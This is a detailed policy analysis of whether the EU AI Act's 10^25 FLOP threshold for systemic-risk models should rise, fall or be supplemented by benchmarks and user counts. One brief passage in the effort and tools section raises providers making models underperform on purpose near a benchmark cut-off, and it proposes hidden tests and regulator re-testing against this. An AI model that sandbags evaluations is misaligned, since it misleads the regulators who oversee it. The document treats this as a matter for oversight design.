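The French government asked the Commission in January 2025 to update the threshold, criteria and indicators for systemic-risk models by 2 August that year, when the duties for these models would begin to apply. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that the request was part of France's input to the planned simplification of EU law. France wanted a pause in new legislation and more help for companies in applying existing rules. A delegated act suits that aim because it can change the threshold without reopening the AI Act.

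France also has a company with a direct interest in the threshold, Mistral AI. The French economy ministry wanted to promote start-ups such as Mistral, and Epoch lists the company's Large 2 among the models above 10^25 FLOP, according to Lexis+. Large 2 came out in 2024, and the largest model of that year in the data that Kumar and Manning used needed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so Large 2 would fall below a threshold of 10^26. Whether Mistral's later models would also fall below it depends on how much compute the company used for them.

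Germany also wanted a higher threshold, and later asked for new criteria for high-impact capabilities that would go beyond computing power. The request was in the German government's ten-page list for the Digital Omnibus that October, which heise online covered in *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the German industry federation BDI also wanted revised thresholds for systemic risk. Press reports of the French and German papers don't mention a specific figure.

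*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a June 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before August that year. It argues that 10^25 risks covering less capable models than the legislators intended. It also asks the Commission to stop requiring companies to track the compute they use to generate synthetic data. If that compute no longer counted, some models would fall below the threshold even if it stayed at 10^25, so the Commission would need to consider the two requests together.

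The two governments' interest in their own companies doesn't make the technical argument wrong. Erben and colleagues also concluded that the threshold should rise, based on their analysis of frontier models and regulatory capacity. But the political demands add little to the factual case, because a company's costs are not evidence about its model's capabilities.

### Whether limited capacity can justify an increase

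The legal objection is that Article 51(3) doesn't mention the Commission's workload. A shortage of assessors is neither a technological development nor one of the industrial changes that Recital 111 adds. If a shortage were enough to justify raising the threshold, the Commission could reduce the number of companies it regulates by not hiring assessors.

Supporters of 10^26 can reply that the Commission's enforcement capacity need only influence the choice of a new figure, after technological evidence has shown that a change is necessary. Several thresholds might then reflect the state of the art about equally well, and the Commission could reasonably prefer one it can enforce.

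Suppose capability tests showed that the compute level below which models fall clearly behind the frontier is somewhere between 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission could then take its workload into account in choosing 10^26. But if many models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP still matched the frontier, a lack of staff wouldn't justify excluding them from the presumption.

The study's framework can fit this reasoning if the Commission first identifies the frontier models, then chooses a threshold that covers them, and then works out how many assessors it needs. Choosing a threshold to match the number of assessors would be much harder to defend in court.

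Erben and colleagues write that the older models above 10^25 "likely do not pose systemic risks", but they cite no test results for those models when they recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. The Commission needs capability results, and forecasts of how many models there will be can't replace them.

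## The case for keeping 10^25 or lowering it

The main argument against raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP is that a model doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one. Developers also train models more efficiently than they did in 2023, so 10^25 FLOP now produces a more capable model. If legislators were right to worry about models trained with that much compute in 2023, there is at least as much reason to worry about them today.

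Explicit support for 10^25 or a lower figure is harder to find than support for 10^26. Civil society groups have mostly campaigned for enforcement of the existing rules. In a November 2026 open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to enforce the rules fully and build the capacity to verify what providers report about compute and test results. According to Uuk's summary, the letter takes no position on the threshold. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) describes the scheme as clear, with a presumption above the threshold and designation below it, which supports the structure more than the number. Philipp Hacker came closest to asking for a lower figure when he called 10^25 too high on the day of the political deal in 2023.

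Researchers and campaigners have proposed thresholds of 10^25 FLOP or lower for treaties on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals of 10^21, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and one of 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. None of these proposals was meant to set a threshold for the EU's duties to test and report, so the Commission can't simply adopt one of their figures.

### What a fixed number covers over time

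If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, they cut it 27-fold over three years. (A later section covers the measured rates.) A training run of 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would then achieve what took 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2023, about five times the compute of that year's largest model. On this assumption, even a model that only just exceeds the threshold today would outperform every model the legislators could have had in mind.

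The same calculation supports lowering the threshold. To keep covering the capability achieved with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23. That is close to 10^23, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. The two thresholds would meet a little over four years after 2023, and almost every general-purpose model would then be in the systemic-risk class. Anyone who cites rising capability as a reason to keep 10^25 therefore needs another reason not to lower it.

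There is also a legal problem, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out a fixed level, so a model doesn't have high-impact capabilities just because it beats GPT-4.

Supporters of 10^25 can reply that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They can also point to Recital 111, which says that thresholds should predict systemic risk as well as capabilities, and argue that a model's risk doesn't depend only on its rank. These replies might justify caution about raising the threshold, but the Act's definition still requires a comparison with the most advanced models.

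### Stability

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP helps companies prepare. A company planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for next year knows that it will need the staff and procedures for the heavier duties. If it expected the threshold to change, it might delay that work, or do it and then find it was unnecessary.

Keeping the number also requires no delegated act, so officials could spend their time on supervision. But Recital 111 provides for adjustments, and once the evidence shows a change is necessary, Article 51(3) doesn't allow the Commission to keep the old number just because companies are used to it.

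A threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP for years is also easier to avoid, because developers can plan to train models with 9 × 10^24. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites other scholars' warning that providers may optimise models to fall just below a FLOP threshold without making them less dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute thresholds, argues more broadly that regulators should be able to revise any fixed figure quickly, because new architectures and training techniques would soon make it outdated.

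### Rebuttal

A stronger argument for keeping 10^25 is that mistakes from a low threshold are easier to correct. The provider of a harmless model can contest its classification with test results and technical details it already has, whereas the Commission has to find and designate dangerous models below a threshold that is too high. Supporters of a low threshold can therefore accept some wrong presumptions if rebuttal works well.

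Article 52(2), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, lets a provider argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the guidelines, the provider can show either that the model doesn't match the most advanced models or that it does but still poses no systemic risk.

For the first argument, the provider must submit what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If training hasn't finished, it can submit forecasts based on how performance has grown with scale. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model is likely to use.

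The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one at 10^26 with the same test results.

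The second argument is more contested. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that, to be classified, a model must have high-impact capabilities and also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. This would give providers of highly capable models more grounds to contest classification. The Commission accepts that such a model may exceptionally pose no systemic risk, but it does not accept safeguards as proof. If a model can help someone make a weapon but its provider has trained it to refuse, the Commission still counts the risk as present and treats the refusal training as a way to manage it.

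If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If it then rejects them, the model stays in the class under Article 52(3). Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the provider's heavier duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. It can reverse an acceptance if the facts change substantially or the provider's information was wrong, and it can still designate the model later under Article 52(4).

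The law firm DLA Piper expects the presumption to be hard to rebut, because a provider may have to show that unexpected abilities have not emerged and will not. It also notes that the Commission keeps wide discretion over which models count as the most advanced.

### Models that fall behind later

Rebuttal is poorly suited to the problem Erben and colleagues describe, that 10^25 covers older models that have fallen behind the frontier. A provider that notified the Commission of a leading model in September 2025 would have had no grounds for rebuttal then. By December 2026 the model may be far from the frontier, but under Article 52(2) the provider presents its arguments with the notification, which it has already made.

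Article 52(5) lets providers request a reassessment after six months, but only for models the Commission designated under Article 52(4). Providers whose models entered the class through the presumption have no express right to one. The Commission could accept a second set of arguments from them, but nothing in Article 52 obliges it to. Providers of models still in their grace period may be better placed, because those that have not yet notified the Commission could compare their old models with much more advanced frontier models.

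Another difficulty is that the Act lets providers rebut the presumption only "exceptionally". If most models above 10^25 FLOP had fallen behind the frontier, their providers could hardly all be exceptions, and dozens of rebuttals would take up the time of the small staff that also evaluates frontier models.

No rebuttal decision is publicly known as of early December 2026. Providers may have tried to rebut the presumption without the public knowing, because they send notifications and arguments to the AI Office confidentially through the EU SEND platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection, but no official list appears to be public.

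The claim that providers can correct over-inclusion by contesting the presumption for individual models lacks evidence. The Commission could supply some without naming companies by publishing how many providers have notified it, how many contested the presumption, how many succeeded and how long the decisions took. If it accepted well-founded rebuttals within a few weeks, there would be less need to raise the threshold. If providers waited a year for a decision, or didn't try because they thought it hopeless, the case for keeping 10^25 would lose its strongest argument.

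### Serious risk from smaller models

One reason to lower the threshold is that models below 10^25 FLOP may already be dangerous. In 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that many models were probably above the threshold, but that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, which published his statement, calls it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a DeepSeek model whether or not it exceeded the threshold.

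One efficient model is weak evidence for a lower threshold, because developers of larger models can adopt the same methods. Erben and colleagues report that companies have tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models instead of spending less on compute. The most advanced models then improve, and the efficient model soon falls behind. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, the Commission would have to show that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP keep matching them, not that one did so for a few months.

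A specialised model might be dangerous without matching frontier models in general capability. The most developed example is ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's providers should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

### The example of ESM3

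EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins. A user gives it part of a protein, such as a fragment of its amino-acid sequence or keywords for its function, and the model predicts the rest. This can help researchers design vaccines and treatments, but might also help someone design a pathogen. ESM3 comes in three versions, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the company offers the other two only through an online service with safety filters.

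Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They based these ratings, which they call subjective, on ESM3's documentation and didn't test whether people with access to ESM3 got further than people without it. They also cite other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add to the real-world risk.

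The downloadable version, which is the smallest model, was probably trained with much less compute than the 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP that Qureshi and colleagues report for it. They also report 771 billion training tokens (the units into which developers divide training data). A standard estimate, which Erben and colleagues recommend, is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Reaching 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP would have taken about 165 passes through the data. The 98-billion-parameter version would have needed only two or three passes, so the figure probably belongs to that version.

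A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would only just cover the largest version, which already has safety filters, and would miss the small one, which anyone can run without them. To cover the small model, the Commission would have to lower the threshold from 10^25 by a factor of about 1,500.

Even that wouldn't be enough, because the presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's main test for these is training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines' examples of models outside the definition also include models of physical systems that perform only a narrow set of tasks. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

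Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b) and revise the guidelines. None of these steps requires a lower threshold. The guidelines already allow a model that fails the main test to count as general-purpose if it exceptionally shows significant generality. Qureshi and colleagues also note that Annex XIII, which contains the designation criteria, mentions biological sequences. Changing the threshold in Article 51(2) would not resolve the hard question of whether many different tasks within protein biology amount to "significant generality".

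The European Commission can also designate smaller models that are dangerous for other reasons. In its FAQ, the Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

### What would justify a lower threshold

A threshold of 10^24 would bring in many older models along with any dangerous new ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes that level as the most cautious choice but warns of unnecessary burdens. Erben and colleagues expect a broad threshold to particularly burden research institutions and smaller developers. They suggest a lower threshold might need a date limit to leave out older models. It is unclear whether the Commission could add such a limit under Article 51(3), which lets it amend thresholds but doesn't mention dates.

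The forecasts in the previous section start at 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would first need to count the models between 10^24 and 10^25, then test how many match the most advanced models. If three out of 200 did, it could designate those three individually. If 80 did, and more appeared every month, individual designations would be too slow and a lower threshold would make sense.

The Commission would have to exclude some small models from this evidence. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. The Commission treats a version that a provider distils from its own model as part of the same model. If the original exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the small version is already in the class, however little compute the distillation took.

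Evidence of harm could also support a lower threshold if it showed a pattern across the models that threshold would add. For biological risk, the most useful evidence would be controlled trials that compare what people can do with a model, with ordinary software and with the internet alone. Incident reports would help too, but only providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents. The Commission will therefore have the least information about the models it would need to understand before lowering the threshold, unless it asks their providers or pays for the tests itself.

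## The case for adding capability benchmarks and user numbers

Article 51(3) also lets the Commission "supplement benchmarks and indicators". On one view, this matters more than the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because compute is only a proxy for capabilities, while tests measure them directly. Germany's request for criteria beyond computing power reflects this view, and three of the JRC's 2025 external studies explain how capability tests, safety tests and user numbers could work.

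The structure of Article 51 supports this view. A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, and its provider must then notify the Commission. Below 10^25 FLOP, however, providers have no official test for whether their model qualifies, so this duty is very hard to enforce. A standard capability score with a cut-off would give them such a test. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* also calls for benchmarks and indicators of capability to supplement the threshold.

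User numbers fit Article 51(3) less well. The recital treats a model's reach as an alternative ground for systemic risk, but Article 51(1)(a) mentions only capabilities, and a recital can't add a condition to an article. Annex XIII provides a firmer legal basis for counting users.

### Annex XIII and the power to update it

The Commission must consider seven criteria when it decides whether to designate an individual model.

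| Annex XIII criterion | Who has the facts |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The provider, or anyone if the model is open |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | The provider |
| (c) Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | The provider |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Mostly public |
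| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | The provider, outside testers and the Commission |
| (f) Impact on the EU market due to reach | The provider and companies that host the model |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | The provider and companies that host the model |

Under point (f), the Commission presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This presumption covers only one of the seven criteria. A model with 10,000 business users doesn't enter the class until the Commission designates it.

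Independently of Article 51(3), the European Commission can use Article 52(4) to adopt delegated acts "specifying and updating" these criteria. It could name benchmarks in point (e), raise the figure of 10,000, or set a threshold for the number of end-users. It wouldn't have to show that the change was necessary to reflect the state of the art, because Article 52(4) has no such condition. It is less clear whether the Commission could add a new criterion.

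The Commission would still apply an amended annex only through individual decisions. To have a benchmark score classify models automatically, it would have to rely on Article 51(3), and it is uncertain whether the power to "supplement" benchmarks allows this.

### A single score for capability

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining the results of six public benchmarks:

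- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, each with ten possible answers.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.
- SWE-Bench-verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. To save money, they would use only 50 of its 500 tasks.
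- MLE-Bench-lite tests whether a model can do machine-learning engineering.

Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. They interpret this sum as general capability. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models, from weak to strong, on every benchmark.
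2. For each benchmark, subtract the average score and divide by the spread, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores vary more.
3. Find the weights that capture as much of the variation between models as possible.
4. Apply those weights to the scores of any new model.

They tried this on 33 models with the first four benchmarks, and the weighted sum captured 69% of the variation. A model's score is the weighted sum of its benchmark results, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

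Hobbhahn and colleagues used the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative cut-off. GPT-4o got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four benchmarks, which gives a score of 0.99 before rounding the weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that cut-off. If they had chosen OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only two models would have reached it. They leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, so the method ranks models but doesn't determine which are "the most advanced".

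The ranking differs from one based on compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 used roughly a tenth of that compute, which puts it below the Act's threshold, but it scored 1.83, well above the GPT-4o cut-off.

Small differences in test results matter near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have drawn level with GPT-4o if it had scored about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond, or three or four of the test's 198 questions. To check the method, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the benchmark results, and about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order. That is reassuring for the ranking as a whole, but a legal dispute would concern the few models close to the cut-off.

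### What the capability score would cost

The Commission would need results for a wide range of models tested in the same way. Providers usually have results for the popular benchmarks, and outsiders can test any publicly available model. The Commission can also evaluate models itself under the enforcement powers Stan described.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 per model or takes a skilled person more than three days to set up and run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026. Testing each of them on six benchmarks at those limits would cost up to $462,000 and take about six years of staff time. The real figure should be much lower, because officials could reuse the set-up for every model.

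Evaluators could also stop testing weak models early. In one illustrative scheme, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and must score at least 40% and 45% respectively to move on to the more expensive software tasks. The Commission could therefore afford to also test models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which it would need to do before lowering the threshold.

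### Tests for specific dangers

A general capability score may miss a model that is mediocre overall but unusually useful for a cyberattack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore recommends classifying models on a combination of general capabilities and safety benchmark results.

Under Vanschoren's proposal, all general-purpose models would first take a set of capability benchmarks and some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored highly, gave cause for concern or were intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis would then take more demanding safety tests. He would leave the cut-offs to a group of experts from several disciplines.

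The available tests vary considerably in quality across the four main risks in the code of practice:

- Cyber offence has fairly mature benchmarks, such as Meta's CyberSecEval, which covers both offensive skills and vulnerability to attack.
- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, several groups are developing tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.
- Tests of harmful manipulation are at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI model tries to persuade another to give it money.
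- Tests of loss of control are also at an early stage. Vanschoren cites the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation group. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

Such evidence becomes outdated quickly, as growth in the time horizon shows. In Vanschoren's study, the horizon doubles about every seven months. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks.

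Many safety benchmarks also don't measure the high-impact capabilities that the Commission needs to assess for classification. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how well a model resists prompts for dangerous or illegal content. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time. But a provider can improve this result by training the model to refuse, and the Commission doesn't accept such safeguards as proof that a model poses no systemic risk. A poor result from a weak model is evidence of poor safeguards, not of high-impact capabilities.

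To classify models, the Commission would learn more from testing versions without safeguards. Usually only the provider has such a version of a closed model, though outsiders can often remove the safeguards from an open one. Biological tests also require specialists and secure handling of the results. Providers must already evaluate systemic-risk models, so the Commission can ask for those results, but it has no similar source of results for models below the threshold. Vanschoren also notes the lack of common standards, so two companies' results may not be comparable.

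### How to count users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article written by AI.

They are mainly concerned with bias. A slight political slant in a chatbot's answers may barely affect one person but could influence public debate if millions use the chatbot. They consider these risks less severe than those from the most advanced capabilities, but almost certainly present already. Models behind the frontier can also cause them.

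The proposed count includes anyone who sends a model more than a minimum number of requests in a month. Companies would report:

- registered users of their websites and apps
- internet addresses, as a substitute for people who use a website or app without registering
- customers who connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests.

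API figures alone would miss most users of some models. If a company builds an app on a model and the app has two million users, the model's API provider may see only one customer. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that the app's operator report its own users and that the regulator add up the figures. Someone who uses the same model through two services would be counted twice. Röttger and colleagues expect this double counting to make little difference, but offer no data.

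The suggested thresholds are orders of magnitude, because the EU figures needed to set exact ones don't exist. Companies with thousands of users would have to report, which would probably cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would become relevant to its classification at millions of users. The Commission could get the missing figures by starting the monthly reports several months before it set the final thresholds.

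The developer and the companies that host a model have the best figures on how many people in the EU use it each month. Download counts and news coverage don't show this. Surveys don't work well because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which version of the model.

The Commission might struggle to collect those figures under the Act. Röttger and colleagues use "provider" for any company that makes a model available, including one that hosts someone else's model. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the reporting they propose.

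Article 3(65) also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a company could argue that bias in a popular but mediocre model falls outside the definition. The Commission could point to the Annex XIII criteria on users and to Article 51(1)(b), which refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", but it would have a stronger case if the model were also highly capable. User numbers can't justify a new compute threshold either, because they don't show whether 10^25 FLOP still reflects the state of the art.

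### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which model is more capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought this might already have happened to HumanEval by May 2025, months before the JRC released their study. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5.

Harder benchmarks haven't lasted much longer. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared the tier saturated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, the best score rose from 8% in early 2025 to at least 74.2% in November 2026, when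 Anthropic published its result for Claude Fable 5.2.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. That may be too late, since Epoch gave up on the FrontierMath tier when the best score was still 2.4 points short. However, they would let the regulator set a lower maximum to allow for faulty questions. They also recommend reviewing the benchmarks, cut-off and test procedures every six months.

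The FrontierMath tier lasted 14 months, and adopting a delegated act takes more than half that time, which is too slow for such frequent changes. The act could instead set out how officials choose the benchmarks and the reference model, and leave the current list to guidelines, which officials could update quickly. Companies could object, however, that whether binding duties applied to them would then depend on a non-binding document.

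Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, and it can stay useful as older benchmarks saturate because harder ones can be added. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. A cut-off of 160 would therefore include models up to about a year behind the frontier, which is one way to make "state of the art" measurable.

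But models with similar index scores can differ in practice. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that the two models were roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 17 points lower on tasks from Epoch's own work.

### Effort and tools

A model's score also depends on how testers run the model. In the JRC trial, DeepSeek-R1, a model designed to reason at length, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test set-up failed. The same problem could affect an official test, because their proposed procedure specifies the type of prompt and the number of runs but not how many tokens a model may use.

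More elaborate testing methods can raise scores. An Anthropic model used tools to score 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that the best MMLU-Pro results often came from giving the model 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight attempts. For software tasks, they would give every model the same basic tools, which makes comparisons fairer but may understate what a skilled user can achieve.

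Providers close to a cut-off might also make their models underperform on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputational damage to discourage this, and they would let the regulator's result replace the provider's if the regulator got a much better score with the same method. They also suggest hidden test questions, which would help prevent models from getting inflated scores because they saw the answers in training. The Commission could obtain such questions from independent researchers or write its own.

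### Results before and after training

Providers plan a training run's compute in advance, so the Commission can expect notification while there is still time to ask about their plans for testing and security. Benchmark results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release.

A cut-off based on the most advanced models would also make planning harder, because a competitor's release could raise it before training ends.

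Developers could get an earlier signal from perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. During pre-training, developers usually track its logarithm, called the loss. Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity in November 2026 as a shared measure for industry-wide limits on AI development. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's leaders then called for companies to agree on limits and require safeguards before each increase in capability.

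Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can help forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss the capabilities gained in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies might also respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning.

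Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity before later training, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as at the open-model frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which is uncertain, a fixed perplexity threshold would miss about half of the progress in capabilities.

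Perplexity may still be a better measure than compute alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR commentator who prefers it because much of the progress comes from using compute more efficiently. The Commission would have to make companies measure perplexity on the same text. To check the results, it would also need the pre-trained version of each model, which for most closed models only the developer has.

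The Commission could keep compute as the trigger for early notification and use benchmarks to decide which models stay in the class. A provider planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would notify the Commission before training, then run a standard set of tests on the trained model. If the model scored well below the reference model, the provider could use the result to contest the presumption. The Commission would have to agree to consider results that arrive after the notification.

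## Whether training compute still finds the models the law aims at

A compute threshold is useful only if most of the models above it are ones the Act is meant to target. People disagree about whether this is true of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, partly because they read the Act's definitions differently and partly because they use different estimates of how quickly developers learn to get more capability from each FLOP.

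### A moving frontier or a fixed level of danger

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a threshold used to identify them has to rise as those models advance. Article 3(65) gives some support to a threshold that marks a fixed level of danger, because it defines systemic risk partly by possible harm. But it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so it still depends on the comparison with the most advanced models. A fixed level of danger therefore works better as an extra condition than as a replacement for that comparison.

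Some scholars argue that Article 51 requires systemic risk as well as high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1)(a) mentions only capabilities, but Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting that condition, which would make little sense if capabilities alone were enough. Even if they are right, this doesn't support a low threshold, because requiring both conditions would cover fewer models and still exclude a dangerous model that has fallen behind the frontier.

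In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh object to this focus on the frontier. They see no good reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, often because of how its parts interact. If many banks used models built on similar data, the models could all fail in the same way, however little compute each had needed, so no compute threshold would detect that risk. Their objection mainly supports changing the Act, since they read Article 3(64) as tying systemic risk to the most advanced models.

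The frontier reading is therefore the stronger one under the current text, though the Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

### How fast frontier training compute grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

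The size of the largest run today is harder to establish. Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, so fivefold growth a year would put the largest run of December 2026 at about 6 × 10^27. Epoch's largest listed run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, a twelfth of that projection. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026. Epoch's figure would mean that the largest run has grown 2.2-fold a year since the end of 2023, and the forum post's would mean threefold.

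Developers may have done larger training runs without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute. But growth in training compute may also have slowed. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse this decline.

Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If the other sources of growth stayed the same, annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

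One company's decisions can also move the frontier a long way. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, the largest model accounted for 46% of the year's training compute in 2020 but 15% in 2022. The Commission would need compute figures for several leading models to know whether a jump in the largest run was part of a trend.

### Why cheaper chips matter

A floating-point operation does the same arithmetic on an old chip as on a new one. If a developer repeats a training run of 10^25 FLOP with the same data and methods on chips that cost half as much, it gets essentially the same model. Better hardware therefore changes who can afford to exceed the threshold, but not how capable a model at the threshold is.

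The performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter, covering 24 types, by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures use the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, and real training runs achieve less.

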